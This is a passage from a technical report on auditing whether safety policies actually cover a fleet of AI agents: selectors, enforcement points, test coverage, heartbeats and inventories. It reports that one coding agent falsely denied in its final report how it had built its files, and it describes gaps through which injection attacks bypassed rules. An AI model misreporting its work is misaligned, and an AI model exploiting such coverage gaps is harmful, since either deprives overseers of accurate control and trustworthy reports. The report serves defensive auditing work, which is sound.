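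This comparison can't reveal a gap that exists in both versions, so it would never have found the refund agent. Yuan and colleagues mention Liu and Gouda's proposal to design several versions of the same firewall and check whether they are equivalent. The same method could help here. For example, two engineers who separately write a selector for "production agents" might choose `env=prod` and `env!=dev`. A solver would return `env=production` as a case where the two selectors differ, even though neither engineer had thought of it.

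### Patterns, code and Cedar's restrictions

Amazon's Zelkova translates AWS access policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which can handle numbers and text as well as true-or-false values. The solver must handle text to analyze policies that select by name, but this makes the analysis harder because a name can have any length.

A test for names that start with `ledger_` is easy to analyse. A regular expression such as `mcp__.*__ledger.*` is harder, because a coverage check must consider every name the pattern does not match, and a description of those names can be exponentially longer than the pattern. Some kinds of regular expression can refer back to text they have already matched, and no algorithm can answer every coverage question about those.

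Code is even harder to analyze, because a Claude Code hook can run any script, and no algorithm can decide for every possible script whether some input makes it skip the check. The analyst has to replace the script with an assumption. For an audit, it is better to assume that the script never applies the policy, because assuming that it always does would hide real gaps. The solver will then report some gaps that the script actually closes, and somebody has to read the script to dismiss these false alarms.

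Cedar, the language behind AWS's agent policies, avoids much of this difficulty because it has no loops, regular expressions or user-defined functions. Policy authors can match text patterns only with a wildcard that stands for any run of characters. These limits are reasonable for a safety policy, because few selectors need a loop and, as the six ledger matchers showed, people easily misread regular expressions.

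Cedar's lack of memory is a bigger sacrifice for agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) counts Cedar among the frameworks with stateless rules, which evaluate each request without a record of earlier ones. A rule such as "no payment before approval" therefore works only if other software records the approval and includes it in the request. Cedar's analyser can prove that the rule uses this information correctly but not that the information is true.

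FORGE, which keeps a record of earlier events, makes the opposite trade-off. Its rules can be recursive (defined in terms of themselves) and can call outside functions, including classifiers. Deciding on one action always finishes because the record is finite, but an analysis before deployment has to consider every record that could occur. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are not always complete for fully recursive policies, so finding no problem in such a policy is weaker evidence than the "unsatisfiable" result in the small example above.

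### Finding paths without a check in Linux

An auditor cannot tell from the selectors whether an enforcement point lies on the path. Proving that one does requires analysing the code that carries out the actions, as Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) did for the Linux kernel in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*.

*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) examines a framework that lets administrators choose their own access-control policy. Developers had placed calls to the policy, known as hooks, by hand throughout the kernel's source code. The paper explains that hooks inside the kernel have security and performance advantages over checks at the system-call boundary, but that it is harder to verify that they are all in the right places. Wrapping each of an agent's tools separately,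 instead of checking calls at one gateway, involves a similar trade-off.

Zhang and colleagues used CQUAL, a tool that lets programmers add their own labels to the types of variables in a C program. The method works like this:

1. Every variable that refers to a protected object, such as a file or a network socket, starts as `unchecked`.
2. A function that reads or changes a protected object accepts only a `checked` variable.
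3. A call to a security hook changes the variable from `unchecked` to `checked`.
4. CQUAL reports an error if an `unchecked` variable can reach a function that requires a `checked` one.

If there are no errors, every path the analysis covers has a check. The kernel had too many variables to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to add the labels. They had to check the order of operations inside a function separately, because CQUAL gives a variable the same label throughout.

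In *Type Error Rates* (Zhang, 2002), which reports the results, the analysis produced 524 suspicious paths:

| Part of the kernel | Suspicious paths | Variables involved | Share of protected variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 57 | 10% |
| Memory management | 18 | 17 | 9% |
| Networking | 431 | 308 | 22% |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 | 3% |

Most of these were false alarms. For example, Zhang describes functions that only count how many programs are using an object, or clear a new object before its first use, and neither kind needs a security check. But the analysis also found potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that one was exploitable. They sent the kernel developers a fix, which went into later releases.

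One kind of warning is relevant to agents because the path has a check, but on the wrong object. In an example from Zhang, the code checks permission using a file's directory entry and then changes a separate record that the entry points to. The entry and the record normally belong together, but the check doesn't guarantee that they do. Commey traced failures in coding agents to the same cause.

Zhang calls false alarms the main problem and proposes further automatic analysis to remove them. Reading more than 500 reports to find a few real faults isn't practical, and an operator who tries will probably start skipping reports. Still, this method analyzed paths that no test had exercised, while the group's earlier runtime tools could find a missing hook only if a test program used the path that lacked it.

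A developer could apply the same idea to a harness. Each request from the model would start as `unchecked`, and any function that sends a payment would require a `checked` request. The analysis would find a tool that someone forgot to connect to a gate such as Khan's SoundGate. The analysis would be less reliable in Python, which many agent frameworks use, because Python doesn't enforce declared types. It also couldn't check actions in a shell script that the agent writes after the analysis ends.

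In their proof for Linux, Zhang and colleagues left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects. They also assumed that programs reach protected objects only through the kernel's intended interfaces, and treated bugs that break this assumption as a separate problem.

### NOMOS and rules that cannot work

Many organisations have their agent policies only as written instructions, which a language model can turn into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured what goes wrong in this conversion. Their compiler uses a model to extract rules from a policy document five times, checks each candidate rule and keeps those that most of the runs agree on. A gate then applies these rules to tool calls without using a model.

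Each rule names the tools it guards and a condition, such as "the user has confirmed". A human prepares the list of permitted conditions beforehand. For each one, this person also records which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. NOMOS can therefore check a rule by comparing lists of names, without a solver. Yu and colleagues ran it on airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks:

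| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation for a tool that only reads data | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Total defective** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

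The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two. After merging duplicates and dropping candidates with too few votes, it had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

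Most of these defects block legitimate work, so someone would soon notice them. A dangerous one appeared when Yu and colleagues adapted NOMOS to AgentDojo. If a call lacks an argument that a prohibition reads, the prohibition never takes effect and the gate lets the call through. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through a call that such a rule should have stopped. Attaching a broader condition reduced that to zero, but the agent then completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%.

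Some faults appear only when rules interact. NOMOS checks for two rules that set contradictory requirements for the same tool, but it can miss a deadlock in which each of two rules blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

A workable rule can also have the wrong meaning. One telecoms instruction said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone would send one. NOMOS caught this by replaying old conversations in which the agent had done its job without any gate, and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay flags only rules that refuse too much, so a rule that never takes effect would pass.

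On τ²-bench, the gate cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Every rule in force had passed the checks, but 40 of the shop's 582 calls still broke the policy. The checks establish that each rule can work, but they don't search for calls that need a rule and don't have one.

### FORGE's checks before deployment

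FORGE's analyses come closer to answering that question. They can find an allow rule that contradicts a deny rule, and a rule that is redundant because a more general rule already covers the same cases. The most useful analysis for coverage determines the conditions under which FORGE would block or allow a sensitive action. For example, it could show an operator that a payment can go through without approval when the agent's `env` is `production`, which is the refund agent's gap. The result has to include the default decision for actions that match no rule.

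When a language model translates a written policy into FORGE's rules, Palumbo and colleagues check that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. The first check would catch a sentence that the model skipped, but not a rule that selects too few agents.

Yu and colleagues point out that the FORGE paper doesn't report how often these analyses find a defect. There is therefore less evidence for the analyses than for NOMOS's simpler checks, although the analyses address a question that matters more for coverage.

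### Proofs about a model of the system

All of these tools prove something about a description of the system, and the running system may differ from it. Tether, a monitor from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the system calls. From these, it works out what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. Tether applies the changes to the real system only if the policy allows all of these actions.

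The policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result and that no combination of policies can bypass a required one. Policy authors can also prove their own guarantees, such as that an agent can't use the network after reading a sensitive file. These proofs all depend on what the paper calls a "semantic contract", the translation from system calls to actions. If the translation misses an upload, the upload can still happen even though a proof about uploads is correct.

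Tether's test results have a similar limit. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it blocked every in-scope attack and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Runs were in scope only if Tether could trace every action in them. The researchers excluded runs that relied on background services or databases, which Tether can block but cannot follow in detail, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. The 100% block rate is good evidence for the paths Tether can trace, but an auditor would need to know how many of an organisation's own agents use paths it cannot trace.

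*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer that checks each command before a robot carries it out, and proves that no request can bypass the checks. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from this layer and that the policy has "complete coverage of registered capabilities". The theorem is valid, but an auditor would have to establish independently whether the layer can be bypassed and whether the policy covers everything.

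Qin and colleagues also examined 240,000 decision logs from simulated runs and found no request that had bypassed their layer. This confirms that the simulation matched its design, but it is weak evidence about a real robot, because a command sent over another connection might never appear in the layer's logs. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. The missed actions don't contradict the theorem, since a request can pass through every check and still receive the wrong decision.

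An operator can make the formula match the system more closely by generating it from live settings instead of writing it by hand. The labels, selectors, policy modes and software versions should come from the machines that run the agents, and the solver should run again whenever one of them changes. For the refund agent, a hand-written constraint that `env` is always `prod` or `dev` would have produced a proof of full coverage. A list of the labels in use would have included `production`, and the solver would have returned it as a case the rules don't cover.

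## Testing whether policies fire

A solver can prove that a company's rules select every payment call described in its inventory, but not that the gateway has loaded those rules, or that the call reaches the gateway and gets refused. Somebody has to test that by sending a request through the running system. One request tests the agent's label, the software version, the network route and the policy's mode together, including any mistake the operator left out of the formula.

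However, a test covers only the cases somebody tries. Testing one agent checks only that agent's label, whereas a proof about `env!=dev` holds for every possible label. Testers therefore need to measure how much their tests leave out, and the available measures count different things.

### Rule coverage in access-control policies

Martin, Xie and Yu (2006), in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, worked with XACML, a standard language for access rules. Each rule has a target, which specifies the users, resources and actions it concerns, and may have a further condition. A test request covers a rule if it satisfies the rule's target. For a policy with rules $R$ and a set of test requests $Q$,

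$$\text{rule coverage} = \frac{|\{r \in R : \text{some } q \in Q \text{ satisfies the target of } r\}|}{|R|}$$

Condition coverage is stricter. It requires requests that make each condition true and others that make it false, so a policy with 10 conditions has 20 outcomes to test.

The researchers used mutation testing to find out whether high coverage means good tests. A program makes one small change to the policy, such as turning a permit into a denial, and reruns the tests. The tests catch the change if any decision comes out differently. One kind of change makes a rule apply to no requests, which is also the effect of a badly mistyped selector.

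The researchers generated 50 random requests for each of 10 policies. The requests covered every rule in eight of the policies and at least 84% of the rules in the other two, but on average they caught 51.8% of the changes. For one policy, tests that covered 12 of the 13 rules caught fewer than 20%. A request can satisfy a rule's target without the rule affecting the outcome if its condition is false or another rule overrides it.

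Handwritten tests can miss whole rules. For a conference reviewing system, 11 handwritten requests covered 11 of 15 rules. One of the four missed rules was the last, a denial whose target matches any request, so apparently nobody had tested what happens when no permit applies.

The generator built its random requests from values that appear in the policy, a limitation that matters more for agents. Given a policy for `env=prod`, it would test agents with that label and agents without it, but never an agent labeled `env=production`. Tests for coverage gaps need to take their labels from running agents.

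### Full rule coverage with most agents uncovered

Suppose 20 agents at a company can make payments, and its payment policy selects agents with `env=prod`. The policy has four rules:

- A payment above £500 needs approval.
- A payment to a new recipient needs approval.
- No agent may pay an account on the blocked list.
- No agent may make more than 50 payments a day.

A tester triggers each rule from the invoice agent, and the gateway makes the right decision every time. Rule coverage is 100%. But only six of the 20 agents have the label the policy matches, `env=prod`. The other 14 have `env=production` or no `env` label, so the policy applies to 30% of the agents that need it.

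$$\frac{\text{rules exercised}}{\text{rules in the policy}} = \frac{4}{4} \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{agents subject to the policy}}{\text{agents that need it}} = \frac{6}{20}$$

More tests with the invoice agent would not change either number. The gateway stores the rules, so it can supply the denominator for the first number, but the denominator for the second has to come from an inventory of agents. Someone could call either number "policy coverage".

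Rule coverage can also be the lower of the two figures. If all 20 agents had the right label but the tests triggered only the £500 rule, the policy would apply to every agent, but rule coverage would be 25%.

### Yardstick and NetCov

Network engineers have run into that second pattern. Xu, Beckett and colleagues (2021), in *Test Coverage Metrics for the Network*, describe Yardstick, a system that measures how thoroughly tests exercise the forwarding rules in a network's routers. If $M(r)$ is the set of packets that rule $r$ handles and $T(r)$ is the set of those packets that the tests have tried, then

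$$\text{coverage}(r) = \frac{|T(r)|}{|M(r)|}$$

Yardstick can average this over all the rules, or report what share of rules, connections or routers the tests have touched at all.

In a hypothetical example, two border routers connect a data centre to the outside world, and either should be able to take over if the other fails. The second can't, because its default route is faulty. The tests send incoming traffic through both routers, so they cover 100% of the routers, but they never send outgoing traffic through the second one. When the first router fails, the whole data centre loses its outside connection. A report on rule coverage would have listed the untested route before the failure.

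Microsoft deployed Yardstick in its Azure cloud, where the existing tests for one regional network covered nearly every router but very few of the rules. Weighting each rule by the number of addresses it handles made coverage look high, because one default route handles most addresses. Within a month, engineers had added two tests that raised rule coverage by 89% and interface coverage by 17% (presumably percentage points, since rule coverage started close to zero).

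The new tests found no bugs that the old ones had missed, so the results are better evidence that Yardstick finds untested rules than that it finds faults. Yardstick also found some routers that no test had touched, which surprised the engineers. These routers were legacy machines that couldn't be tested, and Xu and colleagues left them out of the analysis. An auditor should be slower to exclude an old agent that nobody can test, because it may still be able to make payments.

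NetCov, a later tool by an overlapping team, measures test coverage of the configuration files from which routers compute their forwarding rules. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts a configuration line as covered if a test checks the line directly or checks a forwarding rule that the line contributed to. Three tests from earlier work covered 26% of the lines in the configuration of Internet2, a US research network. The researchers then looked at the gaps and wrote three more tests, which raised coverage to 43%.

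Another 27.9% of the lines could never take effect. They included groups with no members and routing policies that no connection used, like an agent policy whose selector matches nothing. Even a test of every forwarding entry would have covered only 41% of the configuration, because some lines matter only after a failure or when a particular message arrives. Ordinary traffic likewise never exercises a kill switch for agents. The Internet2 figures are approximate because the researchers had to simulate the network's state from public routing data.

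These measures record what a test exercises, but not whether the test checks the result. A tester could send a payment of £600 and confirm that the gateway replied without checking whether it withheld the money. The approval rule would count as covered, and the test would pass even if the gateway had let the payment through.

### One policy at four enforcement points

A rule that fires at one enforcement point may not fire at another. Shaw tested this in November 2026 by replaying the same cases through Oathpost's wrapper, MCP gateway, network proxy and coding-agent hook. All four share a decision point, which evaluates the policy with two separately written engines and returns no decision if their results differ on which rules a request breaks.

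The test suite recorded the request that reached the decision point, read the audit log, and used dummy tools and servers that noted whether a call had gone through, rather than relying on what each enforcement point reported. The decision point could evaluate 1,540 of the 1,546 cases. The wrapper could carry all 1,540, so Shaw used the wrapper's results as the baseline.

| Enforcement point | Compared with wrapper | Same result | Could not carry | Of these, due only to test set-up |
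|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 345 | 1,195 | 878 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 347 | 1,188 | 857 |

All 1,865 comparisons agreed on the decision, the verdict of every rule and the audit record. In the remaining five hook cases, mentioned earlier, the hook never consulted the decision point because a preliminary size check wrongly classified valid inputs as oversized. Testing the policy and the decision point alone would not have revealed the fault, because both were correct. Shaw's handwritten cases did not reveal it either, and only the program-generated ones did.

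Fail-open sessions, Oathpost's default, didn't stop these calls. The hook displayed a message saying that observe mode was letting the call run, although the role was in enforce mode. The coding agent's own permission rules then determined whether the call ran. Shaw advises operators to set every enforcing role to fail-closed and to check the counter of undecided calls.

The hook could not carry 77% of the cases, but this is less serious than it sounds. Test programs called adapters convert each case into a form that an enforcement point accepts. The hook's adapter presented every tool as an MCP tool, not as one of the coding agent's own file or web tools, from which the hook can work out a path or an address. The hook may handle those cases correctly, but this study didn't test them.

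The other 331 cases reflect limits of the hook itself. For example, it cannot pass on the chain of agents that a request came through. A rule that allows only one step of delegation lacks the information it needs, both at the hook and at the network proxy. Shaw separated the two kinds of limit by reading the source code, not by testing.

### Rules that never receive their input

A rule can have no effect even when the enforcement point consults the decision point correctly. In Oathpost, each rule returns one of three verdicts: pass, fail or not applicable. Suppose a rule lets a research assistant use `sec_search` only to contact hosts on an approved list. The assistant's calls go through an MCP gateway that has no information about where each tool sends its requests.

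1. The gateway sends the decision point the tool's name and arguments, but no destination.
2. The rule about permitted tools passes.
3. The rule about approved hosts has no destination to compare with its list, so its verdict is "not applicable".
4. No rule has failed, so the decision is ALLOW.

Oathpost's designer intended this behaviour, and two of the system's test cases require it. It makes sense for a calculator, which has no destination, but an operator who enforces a list of approved hosts only at this gateway has no control over destinations. NOMOS's prohibitions had the same weakness when a call lacked the argument they checked.

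When a rule is evaluated but doesn't apply to a call, the decision record includes a "not applicable" verdict, unlike when no selector matches the call and no trace is left. Counting verdicts for each rule at each enforcement point would therefore reveal rules that never apply there. If the rule about hosts is "not applicable" in every decision at one gateway, it restricts nothing there, no matter how many times the decision point evaluated it.

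### Breaking the system on purpose

A test suite may report no differences because it can't detect them. Shaw therefore used fault injection, deliberately breaking a component to see whether the tests catch it. He introduced ten kinds of fault into the gateway, proxy and hook, one at a time. One fault made the enforcement point forward calls that the decision point had denied, and another made it drop a call's arguments before requesting a decision.

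The suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference. The faults came from the suite's own list, so the perfect score shows only that the suite catches the faults it was designed to catch.

When arguments were dropped, the outcome at the faulty enforcement point differed from the wrapper's in 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the outcomes matched, and the missing arguments were visible only in the recorded request. When the proxy dropped the destination, comparing outcomes caught 46 of 131 cases, while comparing requests caught them all.

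Losing an argument from an agent's call has no effect on decisions until a rule depends on it. Suppose a gateway stops passing on the currency of each payment. No rule mentions currency, so every decision is still correct. Months later, somebody adds a rule that allows payments only in pounds, but the currency never reaches the rule. A test that compares the agent's original call with the request at the decision point would find the fault before anyone writes that rule.

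Shaw also applied mutation testing to the software itself. The original handwritten cases missed 73 of 149 small changes to the enforcement points' code. One missed change deleted the field that records whose authority an agent is acting on, though some of the generated cases caught it. Of 343 changes to the policy engines and their shared code, 66% made the two engines disagree on at least one case, so the decision point would have refused to decide. Another 25% passed every test.

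Some of the missed changes are harmless, because a change to the code doesn't always alter what the program does. Martin and Xie's framework in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* includes a step for detecting such changes. Shaw didn't remove the harmless changes, so the 25% is an upper limit on the real faults the tests would miss.

Having two engines doesn't help when both rely on the same faulty code. Five changes to shared code made both engines return the same wrong answer, and the tests caught them only because a person had written down the right answer beforehand. This weakens the case for relying on generated tests, which found the fault in the hook but check only that the components' results match, so they miss mistakes the components share.

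Shaw built Oathpost, the test suite, the generated cases and the list of faults, and the tests didn't involve a real coding agent. The source code wasn't public when the paper appeared, so others could recheck the calculations but not repeat the experiments. The agreement between the four enforcement points is therefore a finding about Oathpost only. The method would work on other products, and comparing the recorded requests is probably its most useful part.

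### What an empty log means

A log with no violations looks the same whether a hook checked every action or never ran. Fawcett (2026) encountered this in *Rebuild Dossier* while testing a tool that has coding agents rebuild an existing application from a specification. One of the tool's hooks is meant to stop the agent from building pages that no test requires, and another runs the tests after each edit.

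Some trials ran the agent as a Claude Code subagent working in a separate project directory. Claude Code loads hooks from the directory where the main session started, so the hooks in the subagent's project never ran. No error appeared and no action was blocked, which is also what happens when hooks run and find nothing wrong.

Fawcett's remedy was a heartbeat file, to which the hook that runs the tests writes the time and a running count before running them. In three trials on a shopping application, Fawcett looked for the file every 20 seconds and it never appeared, which showed that the hook had not fired once. The instructions told the agents to build one tested piece at a time, but two of the three wrote all 15 of their files in a single burst. One of those two denied this in its final report, so the file is a more reliable check than an agent's own account.

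A heartbeat helps only if somebody reads it. In an earlier comparison, Fawcett deleted the working directories without looking for the heartbeat file, so nobody can now tell whether the hooks ran. Fawcett calls the heartbeat "observability, not enforcement", because it can reveal a missing hook but can't block anything.

In October 2026, Fawcett published corrections to the report that revealed a more serious limit. Until 22 September, the hook that should have blocked untested pages crashed on every call in every released version, and Claude Code let the edits proceed. A different hook writes the heartbeat file, so the file could have been up to date the whole time. Because a heartbeat is evidence only about the hook that writes it, the blocking hook should write its own, and only after it has reached a decision.

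An empty log can also mean that no agent tried anything forbidden. In 12 other runs, agents were forbidden to build 6 or 19 pages, and a hook either blocked attempts or only logged them. No agent tried in either condition, so the blocking runs don't show whether the hook would have stopped an attempt.

| Why the log is empty | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The hook never ran | A missing or old heartbeat |
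| The hook crashed before deciding | No heartbeat from that hook after its decision |
| The hook's list of forbidden actions was empty | A forbidden test call that succeeds |
| No agent tried anything forbidden | A recent heartbeat, and a forbidden test call that the hook refuses |

The third cause also occurred in the shopping trials. A bug had left the list of forbidden pages empty, so a working hook would have had nothing to block.

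### Planted calls that the policy must refuse

The most direct test is to send a call that the policy must refuse and check that the call is refused. guardscope does this before each run. Fawcett told agents to attempt four forbidden changes while a hook was running. The hook refused the two made through the file tools and missed the two made by a route it didn't monitor.

Those refusals came from a hook Fawcett had written for the evaluation, while the hook in the released package was still crashing on every call. A planted call tests only the copy of the control that receives it, so an operator has to send it through the system the real agents use.

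The test call also has to come from the right agent. If the security team creates a test agent with the label `env=prod` and has it attempt an unapproved payment, the gateway refuses and the test passes. But the refund agent is labeled `env=production`, which the policy doesn't match, so it can still pay without approval. Sending the call under each real agent's identity and labels would reveal this gap. Because that call might succeed, it must be harmless, such as a one-penny refund to an account the company owns.

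A refusal can also come from something other than the policy. The payment service may reject a planted refund because the order number doesn't exist, even though no policy checked the refund. The tester should therefore look for a decision record that names the expected rule. A gateway that refuses everything would also pass the test, so the tester should send a similar permitted call for each forbidden one and check that it succeeds.

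A test at start-up can't detect a control that fails later. Equifax's inspection device would have passed on the day its certificate was installed. A daily test that sent a harmless imitation of an attack through the encrypted connection would have started failing when the certificate expired.

Even a daily test repeats the same few calls, and Oathpost's hook failed only on unusual ones. To find a fault like that, the operator also has to vary the arguments, including values that no agent has sent before.

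## Auditing a fleet of agents step by step

A test call can reveal a gap only for an agent the tester knows about, and a solver checks only the agents its inventory allows. An audit of a whole fleet therefore starts with a list of agents that doesn't come from the policy system.

1. List every agent and every tool path it can use, from sources independent of the policy system.
2. State which policy each pair of agent and path requires.
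3. Evaluate the policy's selectors against each pair.
4. Check whether an enforcement point lies on each path.
5. Check whether the policy is in force there, including its mode, any policy that overrides it and what happens when the check fails.
6. Send a harmless forbidden call along each path and confirm that the policy refuses it.
7. Repair each gap, or record who has accepted it.
8. Repeat the audit whenever an agent, a tool, a policy or a software version changes.

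The security team should write down the requirements in step 2 before looking at the selectors, because someone who has just read `env=prod` in a policy may well conclude that the organisation meant to cover only agents with that label.

### Five agents and 12 pairs

Suppose a company has five agents and requires one safety policy, enforced at a gateway, for every tool they use. The policy caps refunds, limits which customer records an agent may open or change, and blocks risky commands and deployments. It selects agents with the label `env=prod` and tools whose whole name matches `ledger.*`, `crm.*`, `web.*`, `shell.*`, `file.*` or `deploy.*`.

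| Agent and label | Tool | Label matches | Name matches | Crosses gateway | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, `env=prod` | `ledger.read` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | `ledger.refund` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Support, `env=prod` | `crm.read` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | `crm.write` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | `ledger.refund` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Research, `env=production` | `web.fetch` | no | yes | yes | yes |
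| | `crm.read` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Coder, `env=prod` | `shell.run` | yes | yes | no | – |
| | `file.edit` | yes | yes | no | – |
| | `ops-deploy.run` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Coder's helper, no label | `shell.run` | no | yes | no | – |
| | `file.edit` | no | yes | no | – |

Each fault has an ordinary cause. Research's owner typed `production` instead of `prod`. The pattern `deploy.*` has to match the whole name, so it misses `ops-deploy.run`, which begins with `ops-`. Coder and its helper run commands and edit files on their own machine, so those calls never reach the gateway. During a trial, an engineer added a more specific rule that puts `ledger.refund` in record-only mode, then forgot about it.

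Applying the conditions in turn gives

$$12 \;\xrightarrow{\text{label}}\; 8 \;\xrightarrow{\text{tool name}}\; 7 \;\xrightarrow{\text{gateway}}\; 5 \;\xrightarrow{\text{in force}}\; 3$$

so coverage is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Two agents can issue refunds, and the cap restrains neither of them.

An auditor should check every condition for every pair, even after one has failed. The helper has no label, and its calls also run locally. If the auditor recorded only the missing label, someone would add it and the helper would still run unchecked.

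### What an incomplete inventory hides

The 25% figure depends on having all 12 pairs on the list. The next table shows the result if the auditor starts from a shorter list and then repairs every gap found with that list. The table assumes that each agent has used each of its tools at least once, so the gateway's log contains every call that can pass through the gateway.

| Source of the inventory | Pairs listed | Reported coverage before repairs | Reported coverage after repairs | True coverage after repairs |
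|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that the policy's label selects | 8 | 38% | 100% | 67% |
| The gateway's log | 8 | 38% | 100% | 67% |
| A register that omits the helper | 10 | 30% | 100% | 83% |
| All five agents | 12 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Every audit ends with a report of 100% coverage. The shorter lists also make the fleet's coverage look higher at the start, because most or all of the pairs they leave out are uncovered.

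Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing on platforms the company uses to collect human feedback on its models. In its February risk report, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so its assessment could not have accounted for the missing filters. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. It still raised its February risk assessment from very low to low, and it now considers other unknown gaps more likely.

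Large organisations struggle to list even their computers, which change less often than agents do. Since 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security has run a programme that gives federal agencies tools for discovering the hardware and software on their networks, at an estimated cost of about $10 billion through 2031. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed 23 of these agencies. Sixteen reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices, and 20 reported problems with data integration and quality. Seven had to correct data by hand for their mandatory security reports, three of them every time. Although 22 of the 23 said the programme had helped reduce their exposure to attack, these problems suggest that a discovery tool alone doesn't produce a reliable list.

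Government lists of AI systems have had similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which had 126 active AI projects in June 2025. The inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were for building criminal cases. Another 43 projects had begun before the first public inventory in August 2022, but the IRS added them to its internal list only in 2023 or later. In November 2022, the IRS started work on a system that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but it didn't add the system to the inventory until June 2025. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't determine why, because of missing documentation and staff turnover.

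Changing definitions caused part of the IRS's delay. Government guidance required agencies to list every regression model, a basic statistical method, in 2023 but not in 2024. A company must similarly decide whether a nightly script that uses a model to sort emails counts as an agent. An auditor should record the definition next to the total, since changing the definition alone can make a fleet appear to grow or shrink.

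### Finding agents that nobody registered

An audit rarely finds everything from a single source. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) describes how six US departments searched for equipment from five Chinese companies. The departments used inventory records, network scans, purchase records and physical searches, and each combined at least two of these. Most said their scans covered between 76% and 100% of their network equipment.

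The Department of Defense's 2019 search for video surveillance equipment shows what a scan can miss. The department found more than 300 devices from these companies on its main network and more than 1,000 not connected to it. A scan of that network could have found only about a quarter of all these devices. Staff found the others by inspecting cameras and recorders in person, which takes far more time.

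For agents, the equivalent sources might be these:

| Source | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of approved agents | Agents with an owner and a purpose | Anything nobody registered |
| Accounts and access tokens | Agents with their own credentials | Agents that borrow a person's account |
| Bills from model providers | Any use of a paid model | Which agent made the call, if several share a key |
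| Process records from each machine | Local tool servers and helpers | Agents on another organisation's machines |
| Logs of payment and customer systems | Every account that reached the system | Agents with access they haven't yet used |

In the example fleet, Coder's helper uses Coder's account and model key, and none of its calls go through the gateway, so it would show up only in the process records. Agents that appear in one source but not another are therefore good ones to check first.

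Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many agents appear on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one list has $n_1$ agents, the other has $n_2$ and they share $m$, then

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a register lists 80 agents, the process records list 60, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100, but the two lists together contain 92, so about eight agents are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. Agents missing from one list tend to be missing from others too, so the true number missing is probably higher.

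Combining lists also requires a reliable way to tell whether two entries refer to the same agent. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found that one agency's tools had given at least two identifiers to about 40% of its hardware, a fault that has since been fixed. Duplicates can make coverage look better than it is. If Support appeared twice in the example fleet, the list would have 15 pairs, five of them covered, and measured coverage would rise from 25% to 33%.

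*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and linking it to a named owner. It advises against shared credentials, which make it hard to trace an action to whoever is accountable for it. The report also warns that a company may think it controls every agent in a system when a customer or supplier is using an agent at the other end. If an outside agent can reach the company's tools, the inventory needs an entry for it.

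It is unclear how many organisations could produce such a list in 2026, because the available figures come from surveys whose backers have a commercial interest. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations claim high visibility into their agents and that 82% had unknown agents. If both figures describe all 418 responses, at least half of the respondents claimed high visibility and had unknown agents. Token Security, which sells controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

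In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, published by the identity software vendor Okta, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026*, a survey of 750 business leaders commissioned by the software vendor AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. These are percentages of security chiefs and organisations, not agents, so they don't show what share of agents is in an inventory. An auditor would learn more by comparing two of the company's own lists.

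### Testing approvals and shutdowns

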